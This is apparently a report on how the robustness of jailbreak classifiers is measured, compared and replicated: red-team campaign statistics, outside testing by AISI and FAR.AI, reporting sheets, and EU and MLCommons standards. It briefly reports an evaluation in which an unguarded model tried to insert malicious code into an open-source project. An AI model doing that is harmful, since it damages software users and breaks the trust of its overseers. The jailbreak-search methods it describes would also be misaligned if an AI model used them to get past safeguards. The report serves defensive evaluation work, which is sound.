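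Recruitment may be harder than funding. The first programme's 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, so the developer would need about 1,600 people like them. Only about 800 people applied to that programme. The developer could instead run a smaller trial to look for a 3.7-fold difference, which would require about 16,000 hours, 600 people and $320,000. The developer would also have to leave both systems unchanged throughout, even if red-teamers reported a serious weakness in one of them.

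### What a trial could not settle

A trial compares two classifiers at only one pair of thresholds. The new classifier might catch more attacks than the other when both refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, but fewer when both refuse 0.5%. Testing several refusal rates would require a separate trial for each.

Past red-teaming could also favour the newer system. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on recorded attacks, they used only attacks by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, which implies that other red-teamers' work was. A classifier trained on earlier campaigns should do well against returning participants who reuse their favourite techniques. Recruiting only newcomers would reduce this problem but exclude many of the best attackers, and real attackers may differ from both groups.

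A trial of products from different companies could show which one red-teamers break more often, but not why. Companies are unlikely to let a competitor's classifier guard their model, so each classifier would come with its own model, refusal training and software.

The result also wouldn't settle which defence a developer should use. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a treatment with better survival may still have worse side effects or cost too much. The cascade needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing power, so a developer could reasonably choose it even if it proved slightly easier to break in a trial.

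## Replicating a robustness figure independently

Anthropic ran the campaigns behind its four published discovery rates, wrote the questions, graded the answers and decided which queries to count. An outsider who wants to check the final system's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries could recalculate it from Anthropic's records, repeat the campaign on the same system, or attack the system with a different method.

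Recalculation catches mistakes in counting. Readers can already do the final division from the published counts, but they can't check earlier steps, such as which users the 5% refusal filter removed or whether two reports describe the same weakness. Even a perfect recalculation would leave out any attack the red-teamers missed.

Repeating the campaign with new people shows how much the result depended on who took part. Using a different method tests the general claim that the system is hard to break, including against attacks the original red-teamers didn't try. This second approach can't confirm the figure of 0.005, because it will usually define success and measure effort differently.

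### What each check requires

| Item | Which check needs it | Who holds it | Main reason for withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen copy of the model, classifiers, thresholds and software | Repeat campaign | Developer | It still has weaknesses that the developer has since repaired |
| Target questions | Repeat campaign | Developer and its red-teamers | They point to the difficult steps in building a weapon |
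| Rubrics | Repeat campaign, and any regrading | Developer, which may show some to red-teamers | They list what a harmful answer contains |
| Unguarded model | Repeat campaign, if the team rebuilds the rubrics | Developer | It answers dangerous questions |
| Logs and reports | Recalculation | Developer | They contain working attacks, harmful answers and personal data |
| Permission to attack | Repeat campaign or different method | Developer | Criminals could pose as researchers |

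Some of these reasons are strong. A full rubric is effectively an outline of a dangerous answer, and unguarded models can cause trouble during a test even when experts run it. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes AISI cyber evaluations in which the models had internet access and no misuse filters. AISI reviewed 122 runs, and in the most serious incident a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 events that AISI identified to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another company's models. A team that needs an unguarded model only to write rubrics can reduce this risk by giving it no tools or internet access.

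The case for withholding all of the logs is weaker, because an outsider needs only a table with one row per user to recalculate a discovery rate. Each row would give a random ID, the number of queries sent, the number refused and the number of vulnerabilities found. The table would contain no prompts, answers or names, but anyone could use it to try other filter thresholds or calculate intervals that allow for differences in users' skill. Checking the grades would require the text of the answers, but a few vetted people could read those on Anthropic's premises.

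A frozen copy is probably harder to get. Developers fix weaknesses as testers report them, which protects users but means each test result applies to a version that no longer exists. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

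A change of model version can reverse a result. When Timm and colleagues ran their expert's 500 attacks on Grok 4.3, ten were universal in biology. None were on Grok 4.5, which they tested two weeks later, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains. Someone who repeated the biology test on Grok 4.5 could have wrongly concluded that the first result was a mistake.

Permission matters because a replication team behaves much like an attacker. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or ban accounts that show signs of malicious intent or escalate towards harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Legal protection for security researchers may not apply either, because developers often exclude jailbreaks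 from their security programmes.

Anthropic and OpenAI permit outside testing through their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, so they could repeat a measurement but would need the company's consent to publish it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a report without such an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. It pays nothing, which may limit how much effort people put in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in wider outside testing, since Gleave heads FAR.AI, but they support their account by quoting the programmes' rules.

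### What outside testers have found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They had far more help than bounty participants, because they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences, see the classifiers' scores in real time, and read Anthropic's notes on known vulnerabilities.

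The government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic does not give the number of jailbreaks, queries or hours, so readers can't calculate a rate.

Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system, but report no figures from those tests. AISI's own comparison of jailbreak times doesn't name the systems, so readers can't match those times to Anthropic's campaigns. Outsiders have tested the classifiers at length, but none of these publications gives a figure that can be compared with 0.005.

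Other results show how much depends on who searches and how. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade that its participants had missed, and AISI and FAR.AI got different results on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Versions that OpenAI improved between rounds | Public version, week of 13 July 2026 |
| Inside information | Exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | None used |
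| Attacks | Developed over several rounds of testing | 1,500 fixed in advance |
| Tasks | Cyber, including long tasks for AI agents | 360 questions in five domains, with no agent tasks |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round, often within hours | None |

These results are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and it used only fixed attacks. AISI's testers had information that real attackers would lack, which probably made their search faster. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

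The two organisations also differed on GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber query in its test. OpenAI had supplied those queries (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), so the result might not hold for queries written by someone else.

OpenAI's own search gave a more favourable result than AISI's. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attack succeeded on 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10% with the original safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. But the 0% applies only to this attack, and AISI found others in every round. OpenAI published both findings in the same document, but a reader who saw only the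 automated result would have had little reason to expect AISI's.

### Possible arrangements for outside testing

An evaluator working inside the developer could use the logs, rubrics and a frozen copy without any dangerous material leaving the company. This is the only arrangement discussed here that would allow a full recalculation of a published rate. The government tests of Anthropic's classifiers came close to this arrangement, but they were voluntary, and the public account of them comes from Anthropic. An inside evaluator needs a guarantee that the developer can't suppress a bad result. The contract could list figures that the evaluator will publish whatever they turn out to be, such as the number of findings, queries and hours, none of which would help an attacker.

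A third party could write a set of questions and rubrics, keep it sealed, and use it to test every company's system. Developers then couldn't train on the questions or choose ones that suit their product. OpenAI used its own jailbreak evaluations to show that Astra refuses more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing both models on a sealed set would show whether the gap persists on attacks OpenAI didn't select.

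Keeping the set sealed is difficult because the developer's servers receive every question a tester sends. The third party could replace the questions after each test, or the developer could run a frozen copy on machines whose logs it can't read. Human red-teamers also need questions to work on, so they could develop an attack on practice questions and submit written instructions for the third party to apply to the sealed ones. This would exclude attacks that need an expert's judgement at every step.

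The questions are also hard to write. Timm and colleagues asked two outside experts to rate each of their 180 technical questions. The experts partly disagreed about whether the chemistry and explosives questions were realistic and clearly harmful.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that could hold such a set. It would grade jailbreak reports against a shared rubric, notify all affected companies and publish statistics. They modelled it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. A clearinghouse would make the numerators of different companies' figures more comparable, but reports alone can't provide a denominator.

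Laboratories could also share an open system, made up of an open-weight model and a published classifier. They could use it for Kaur's check, which measures how well a search method breaks a system known to be vulnerable. Anyone could keep an exact copy, so the version would never change. Suppose two teams each spend 500 hours on the shared system, and team A finds 12 weaknesses while team B finds three. If team B later finds nothing in 500 hours on a commercial product, that is weaker evidence that the product is secure than the same result from team A.

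The difference in skill might not carry over to better-defended products. For example, a team that relied on fixed attacks could do well on the shared system but badly against a product that resists such attacks. An open system is also hazardous if it contains real weapons questions. Its classifier could instead block questions about a harmless subject such as baking, although some of the techniques that broke it might still work on real products.

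### What would count as agreement

Suppose a second team repeats the campaign on Anthropic's final system with another 198,000 queries, and the true rate is exactly what Anthropic measured. The team has a 37% chance of finding no vulnerabilities, a 37% chance of finding one, and a 26% chance of finding two or more. The two campaigns are therefore likely to produce different counts even if nothing has gone wrong.

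In a two-sided exact test at the 5% level, the second team's result would not differ significantly from Anthropic's one finding if it had anywhere from zero to seven, so its rate could be up to seven times as high. For the first-generation design, where red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities, a repeat of the same size could find anywhere from five to 26 without a significant difference.

The absence of a significant difference is too weak a standard for agreement. The teams could instead choose a margin in advance, such as a factor of two, and require the 90% interval for the ratio of their rates to lie within it. If the true rates are equal and both teams make the same number of queries, the number of findings each needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

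2 × ((1.645 + 1.28) / ln 2)² ≈ 36.

At a rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries, each team would have to send about seven million queries. Laboratories are unlikely to pay for that, so teams with few findings need other ways to compare their work.

The two teams can start by grading each other's answers without seeing the original verdicts. Timm and colleagues had a second person label 120 of their 600 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 means the labellers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If both labellers had passed half of the answers, they would have agreed on 90% of them. But the labellers belonged to the same red team and had practised together on ten examples, so two organisations with different rubrics would probably agree less often.

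The teams can also try each other's successful attacks on the frozen copy. If one team's universal jailbreak works when the second team runs it, this confirms that the jailbreak exists, no matter how long the second team searched without finding it.

The overlap between the two teams' findings can also be used to estimate the total number of weaknesses. Suppose team A finds six distinct weaknesses, team B finds four, and three are the same. Team A has found three-quarters of team B's weaknesses, so if it has also found three-quarters of all the weaknesses, there are 6 × 4 / 3 = 8 in total. With only one weakness in common, the estimate would be 24, and the teams would have reason to think that most weaknesses remain undiscovered, even if they reported identical rates. These estimates are very rough with so few findings, and probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easiest weaknesses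 first.

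## What a complete robustness report should contain

Outsiders can't replicate a developer's results without access that only the developer can grant, but the developer could settle many doubts about its published figures by adding one page to its report. The sheet below lists nine items for that page, roughly in the order a reader needs them.

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
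| 1. System and operating point | Version, guarded model, settings, test dates, refusal rates | Crediting a defence that blocks nearly everything, or applying a result to an untested version |
| 2. Success and grading | Questions required, pass mark, rule for duplicates, grader's error rates | Mistaking a stricter definition for a stronger defence |
| 3. Attackers | Number, skill, pay, access, feedback | Mistaking a weak search for a strong defence |
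| 4. Exposure | Queries, hours, people and reports, each with its counting rule | Lowering a rate by padding the denominator |
| 5. Raw counts | Number of attacks at each level of success | Hiding that a rate rests on one finding |
| 6. Intervals | A range for every rate, and the method | Ranking systems by chance differences |
| 7. Excluded findings | How many, and the reason for each | Discarding inconvenient results |
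| 8. Outside findings | Known jailbreaks by anyone else | Reading "none in this campaign" as "none exist" |
| 9. Changes since the last campaign | Questions, rules, pay, guarded model, training data | Crediting the classifier with an effect of the new rules |

Every item needs an entry, even if the entry is "none". If a developer leaves the line for excluded findings blank, readers can't tell whether it excluded nothing or didn't report what it excluded.

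A complete report should first list every setting that affects the result. Timm and colleagues list each model's reasoning level, which controls how much it reasons before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They also report capping answers at 8,192 tokens for some models and 128,000 for others, and say the lower cap may have cut short fewer than 0.1% of answers.

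The grader's error rates are estimates too, so the second item should include their precision. Goel and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose this in advance, by setting a tolerated relative error *ε* and an allowed probability *δ* of exceeding it. Suppose *ε* is 20% and *δ* is 5%. An evaluator who measures a miss rate of 10% can then be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 8.3% and 12.5%. By the usual approximation, this takes

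(1.96 / 0.2)² × 0.9 / 0.1 ≈ 864

answers that people have labelled as real successes. The relative target becomes very expensive when errors are rare, so Goel and colleagues add a third parameter, *γ*, the error rate below which a fixed margin applies instead.

### Anthropic's 2026 system on the sheet

The next table fills in the sheet for the final system described by Cunningham and colleagues.

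| Item | Published | What readers can work out | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. System and operating point | Guards Claude Sonnet 4.5; refuses 0.05% of production queries | At most about 500 harmless refusals per million queries | Dates of the red-teaming; whether red-teamers faced the production threshold |
| 2. Success and grading | More than five of eight answers, each with at least half an unguarded model's rubric score | Nothing further | Grader's error rates; rule for duplicates |
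| 3. Attackers | Top payment of $35,000; free access; sample questions and rubrics | Very roughly 67 people | Actual number, skill, total paid, feedback |
| 4. Exposure | 198,000 queries, counting only users refused more than 5% of the time; 1,736 hours in five-minute buckets | 114 queries an hour | Unfiltered total; scripted queries; people; reports |
| 5. Raw counts | One high-risk vulnerability; none that answered all eight questions | The one success answered six or seven | Attacks that answered five or fewer |
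| 6. Intervals | None | 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Interval for the estimate of hours |
| 7. Excluded findings | None | Nothing | Whether the team excluded any |
| 8. Outside findings | Three organisations attacked "various versions" | Nothing | What they found in this version |
| 9. Changes since the last campaign | New guarded model; a probe as the first stage | The two changes happened together, so their effects are inseparable | Whether the training data included attacks from the previous campaign |

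The estimate of 67 people assumes that each worked about 26 hours, the average among active participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme. Anthropic could look up the actual number, which would be much more useful than this estimate.

Even the refusal rate needs a note on how it was measured. In the main text, Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system typically scores real traffic without blocking it. But in the caption to their comparison of all four systems, they describe the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment. That may be accurate only for the three earlier systems.

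The unreported grader error rate matters most for the claim that no attack answered all eight questions. If Anthropic's grader missed 23.6% of real successes, the rate for the grader used by Timm and colleagues, and its misses were independent across questions, an attack that answered all eight would get full marks only 12% of the time. It would still count as a high-risk vulnerability 71% of the time. Anthropic's miss rate may be much lower, since its 2025 grader tended to score answers too high, but readers have no figure for the 2026 campaigns.

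The paper discloses that outside experts broke the two-stage cascade, but it doesn't report whether anyone broke the final system, which would take only one more sentence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is stronger on this item because it includes the universal jailbreaks that AISI found. It also gives a baseline, the success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack with blocking switched off. But OpenAI measured the search for that attack in GPU hours, which nobody can convert into queries or hours of human work without knowing how the search used them. The two companies' figures aren't interchangeable, because one set describes people looking for new attacks and the other describes what happened to a single attack as the defence changed.

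### What existing standards ask for

To pass FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a listed set of jailbreak techniques reliably gets a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that failing is always informative, since several developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They also say that passing does not make a model secure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target.

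The definition doesn't quantify "readily discoverable", so a pass also depends on how hard the testers looked. If one in every 1,000 possible combinations of techniques were a universal jailbreak, a random search of 1,000 combinations would find none 37% of the time.

MLCommons sets a test procedure but lets each organisation choose the pass level. The organisation should decide before release how large a drop in safety under attack it will accept. Goel and colleagues also list records that an organisation should keep for auditors, and they designed the list to fit ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The records include the exact version and settings of the benchmark, every prompt and response with its time and model version, and results for each kind of harm. They would let an auditor repeat the calculation, but they don't cover attackers' skill or pay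 because the test has no human attackers.

MLCommons grades are mostly relative. A system is "Good" if its share of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times that of a chosen reference model. If the reference gave unsafe responses to 20% of prompts, a system that did so for 29% would still be "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1% unsafe responses. Under attack, it may be impossible for any system to earn that grade, because the draft benchmark's grader wrongly marks many safe responses as unsafe. MLCommons warns that the grader's error rates mean it is not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. In June 2026, the MLCommons website still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a draft.

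### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission says these companies can rely on the chapter to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example. It doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, and its provisions on testing safeguards don't prescribe a unit. One company could report vulnerabilities per thousand queries and another the dollar cost of a jailbreak, and the regulator couldn't compare them.

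The code is more demanding about documentation. Before releasing a model, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report that contains:

- all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had;
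- a description of the safeguards and their limitations.

The company can't redact this report unless national security law requires it to. When it updates the report, it must include a log of what changed and why. In its evaluations, it must also consider how far anyone has already circumvented the safeguards, which should include jailbreaks found outside its own campaigns.

These rules cover much of the first three items on the sheet and parts of the last two. In a campaign like Anthropic's, a random sample of five exchanges out of 198,000 would almost certainly miss the successful attack. The code partly deals with this by requiring companies to include any exchange that materially affects the understanding of a risk. It also requires evaluations to be reproducible, so an official could reasonably ask for counting rules and intervals, but the provisions on evaluation results don't list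 either.

### Whether detail helps attackers

Developers can reasonably object that a full account of a defence's failures would help attackers. This objection is strong for some items in the report and very weak for others.

| Item | Could the detail help an attacker? | Who should see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. System and operating point | Slightly, if the attacker can also see the classifier's scores | Public, with exact thresholds for auditors |
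| 2. Success and grading | Questions and rubrics could, since they outline a dangerous answer; pass marks and error rates could not | Public, with questions and rubrics for auditors |
| 3. Attackers | No | Public |
| 4. Exposure | Totals could not; message logs contain working attacks | Public, with logs for auditors |
| 5. Raw counts | Totals could not; counts by subject show where protection is weakest | Public, with counts by subject delayed until after repairs |
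| 6. Intervals | No | Public |
| 7. Excluded findings | The method could; the number and reasons could not | Public, with methods for auditors |
| 8. Outside findings | The method could; news that a jailbreak exists might encourage others to look | Public after a short delay, with methods for auditors and affected companies |
| 9. Changes since the last campaign | A list of new training topics could reveal gaps in older versions | Public in general terms, with the full list for auditors |

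Anthropic could publish most of what is missing from its sheet. Cunningham and colleagues print examples of the attacks that got past the first-generation design. Those examples would surely help an attacker more than the number of red-teamers would, so security doesn't explain why that number is missing. The simplest explanation may be that they overlooked it, since the paper is mainly about engineering.

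Other publishers already divide their material in this way. Timm and colleagues publish charts of how much individual techniques raised the success rate, but hide the names of the techniques. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other developers and established researchers can request the full version. Goel and colleagues withhold their attacks, and even the titles of the papers they took them from. This protects the benchmark, but readers can't judge whether the attacks resemble real ones.

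An auditor needs to know that a developer hasn't altered the withheld material since the test. The records that Goel and colleagues recommend include hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone edits the file. A developer could publish the hashes of its questions, rubrics and logs alongside its results without revealing what the files contain. An auditor who later received the files could recalculate the hashes and compare them with the published ones.

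Developers also have reasons to withhold information that are unrelated to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation, and that the company usually grades jailbreak reports itself. They also cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They want developers to publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak in enough detail for an expert to apply them. This needn't reveal the list of dangerous facts used to grade each answer. Under their proposal, researchers could ideally appeal to an independent expert, and the developer would have to publish how often it overruled that expert.

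A time-limited delay in publication is a reasonable compromise for weaknesses that a developer hasn't yet repaired. The European Commission's code allows a company to delay publication by independent evaluators for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The AI Office could audit material that remains too dangerous to publish, since it already receives unredacted reports in confidence.

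### When the metric becomes a target

If customers or regulators judge developers by one number, developers will try to improve it, sometimes in ways that don't make anyone safer. A developer could lower its discovery rate by choosing harder questions, paying less for partial successes or inviting more casual participants. The reporting sheet would show these changes but couldn't prevent them.

Developers can also train a classifier on a fixed test. Timm and colleagues gave companies an unredacted version of their report before publication, partly to help them improve their defences. Training on the test is mostly good for a minimum standard, because the aim is for every model to resist well-known attacks. But buyers may treat a pass as evidence of protection against new attacks, when the classifier may only block the listed ones. Timm and colleagues plan to revise the standard as attacks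 and defences change, which should reduce this risk. However, each revision will make new scores harder to compare with old ones unless some of the attacks stay the same.

Hidden test questions are another remedy. MLCommons' main safety benchmark has a practice set that developers can see and a hidden official set. The draft jailbreak benchmark takes its prompts from the practice set, but Goel and colleagues plan hidden prompts for the full version. Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal overfitting. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 10% of 1,200 practice prompts and 14% of 1,200 hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the developer has probably tuned the system to the practice set.

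The European Commission's code bars companies from training their models on the inputs or outputs of certain independent evaluators' tests without permission. But the code's glossary defines "model" on its own as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the rule appears not to cover a small separate classifier. Extending it to classifiers would make attacks found in those tests harder to block, because training on a successful attack is one of the main ways to block it. A better rule might let developers train on the attacks but require a fresh set of attacks for the next published score.

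A target of zero universal jailbreaks creates a different problem, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop looking early. If red-teamers find one vulnerability per 1,736 hours on average, a 100-hour campaign will find none 94% of the time. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the upper end of the rate's confidence interval instead of the count. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.02 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a developer would need about 150,000 queries if red-teamers found nothing, or 237,000 if they found one vulnerability. Anthropic's final system, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, would narrowly fail, but Anthropic could continue the search and try to pass. Developers would then have a reason to run longer campaigns, but also to pad them with useless queries, so an outside auditor should decide which queries count.
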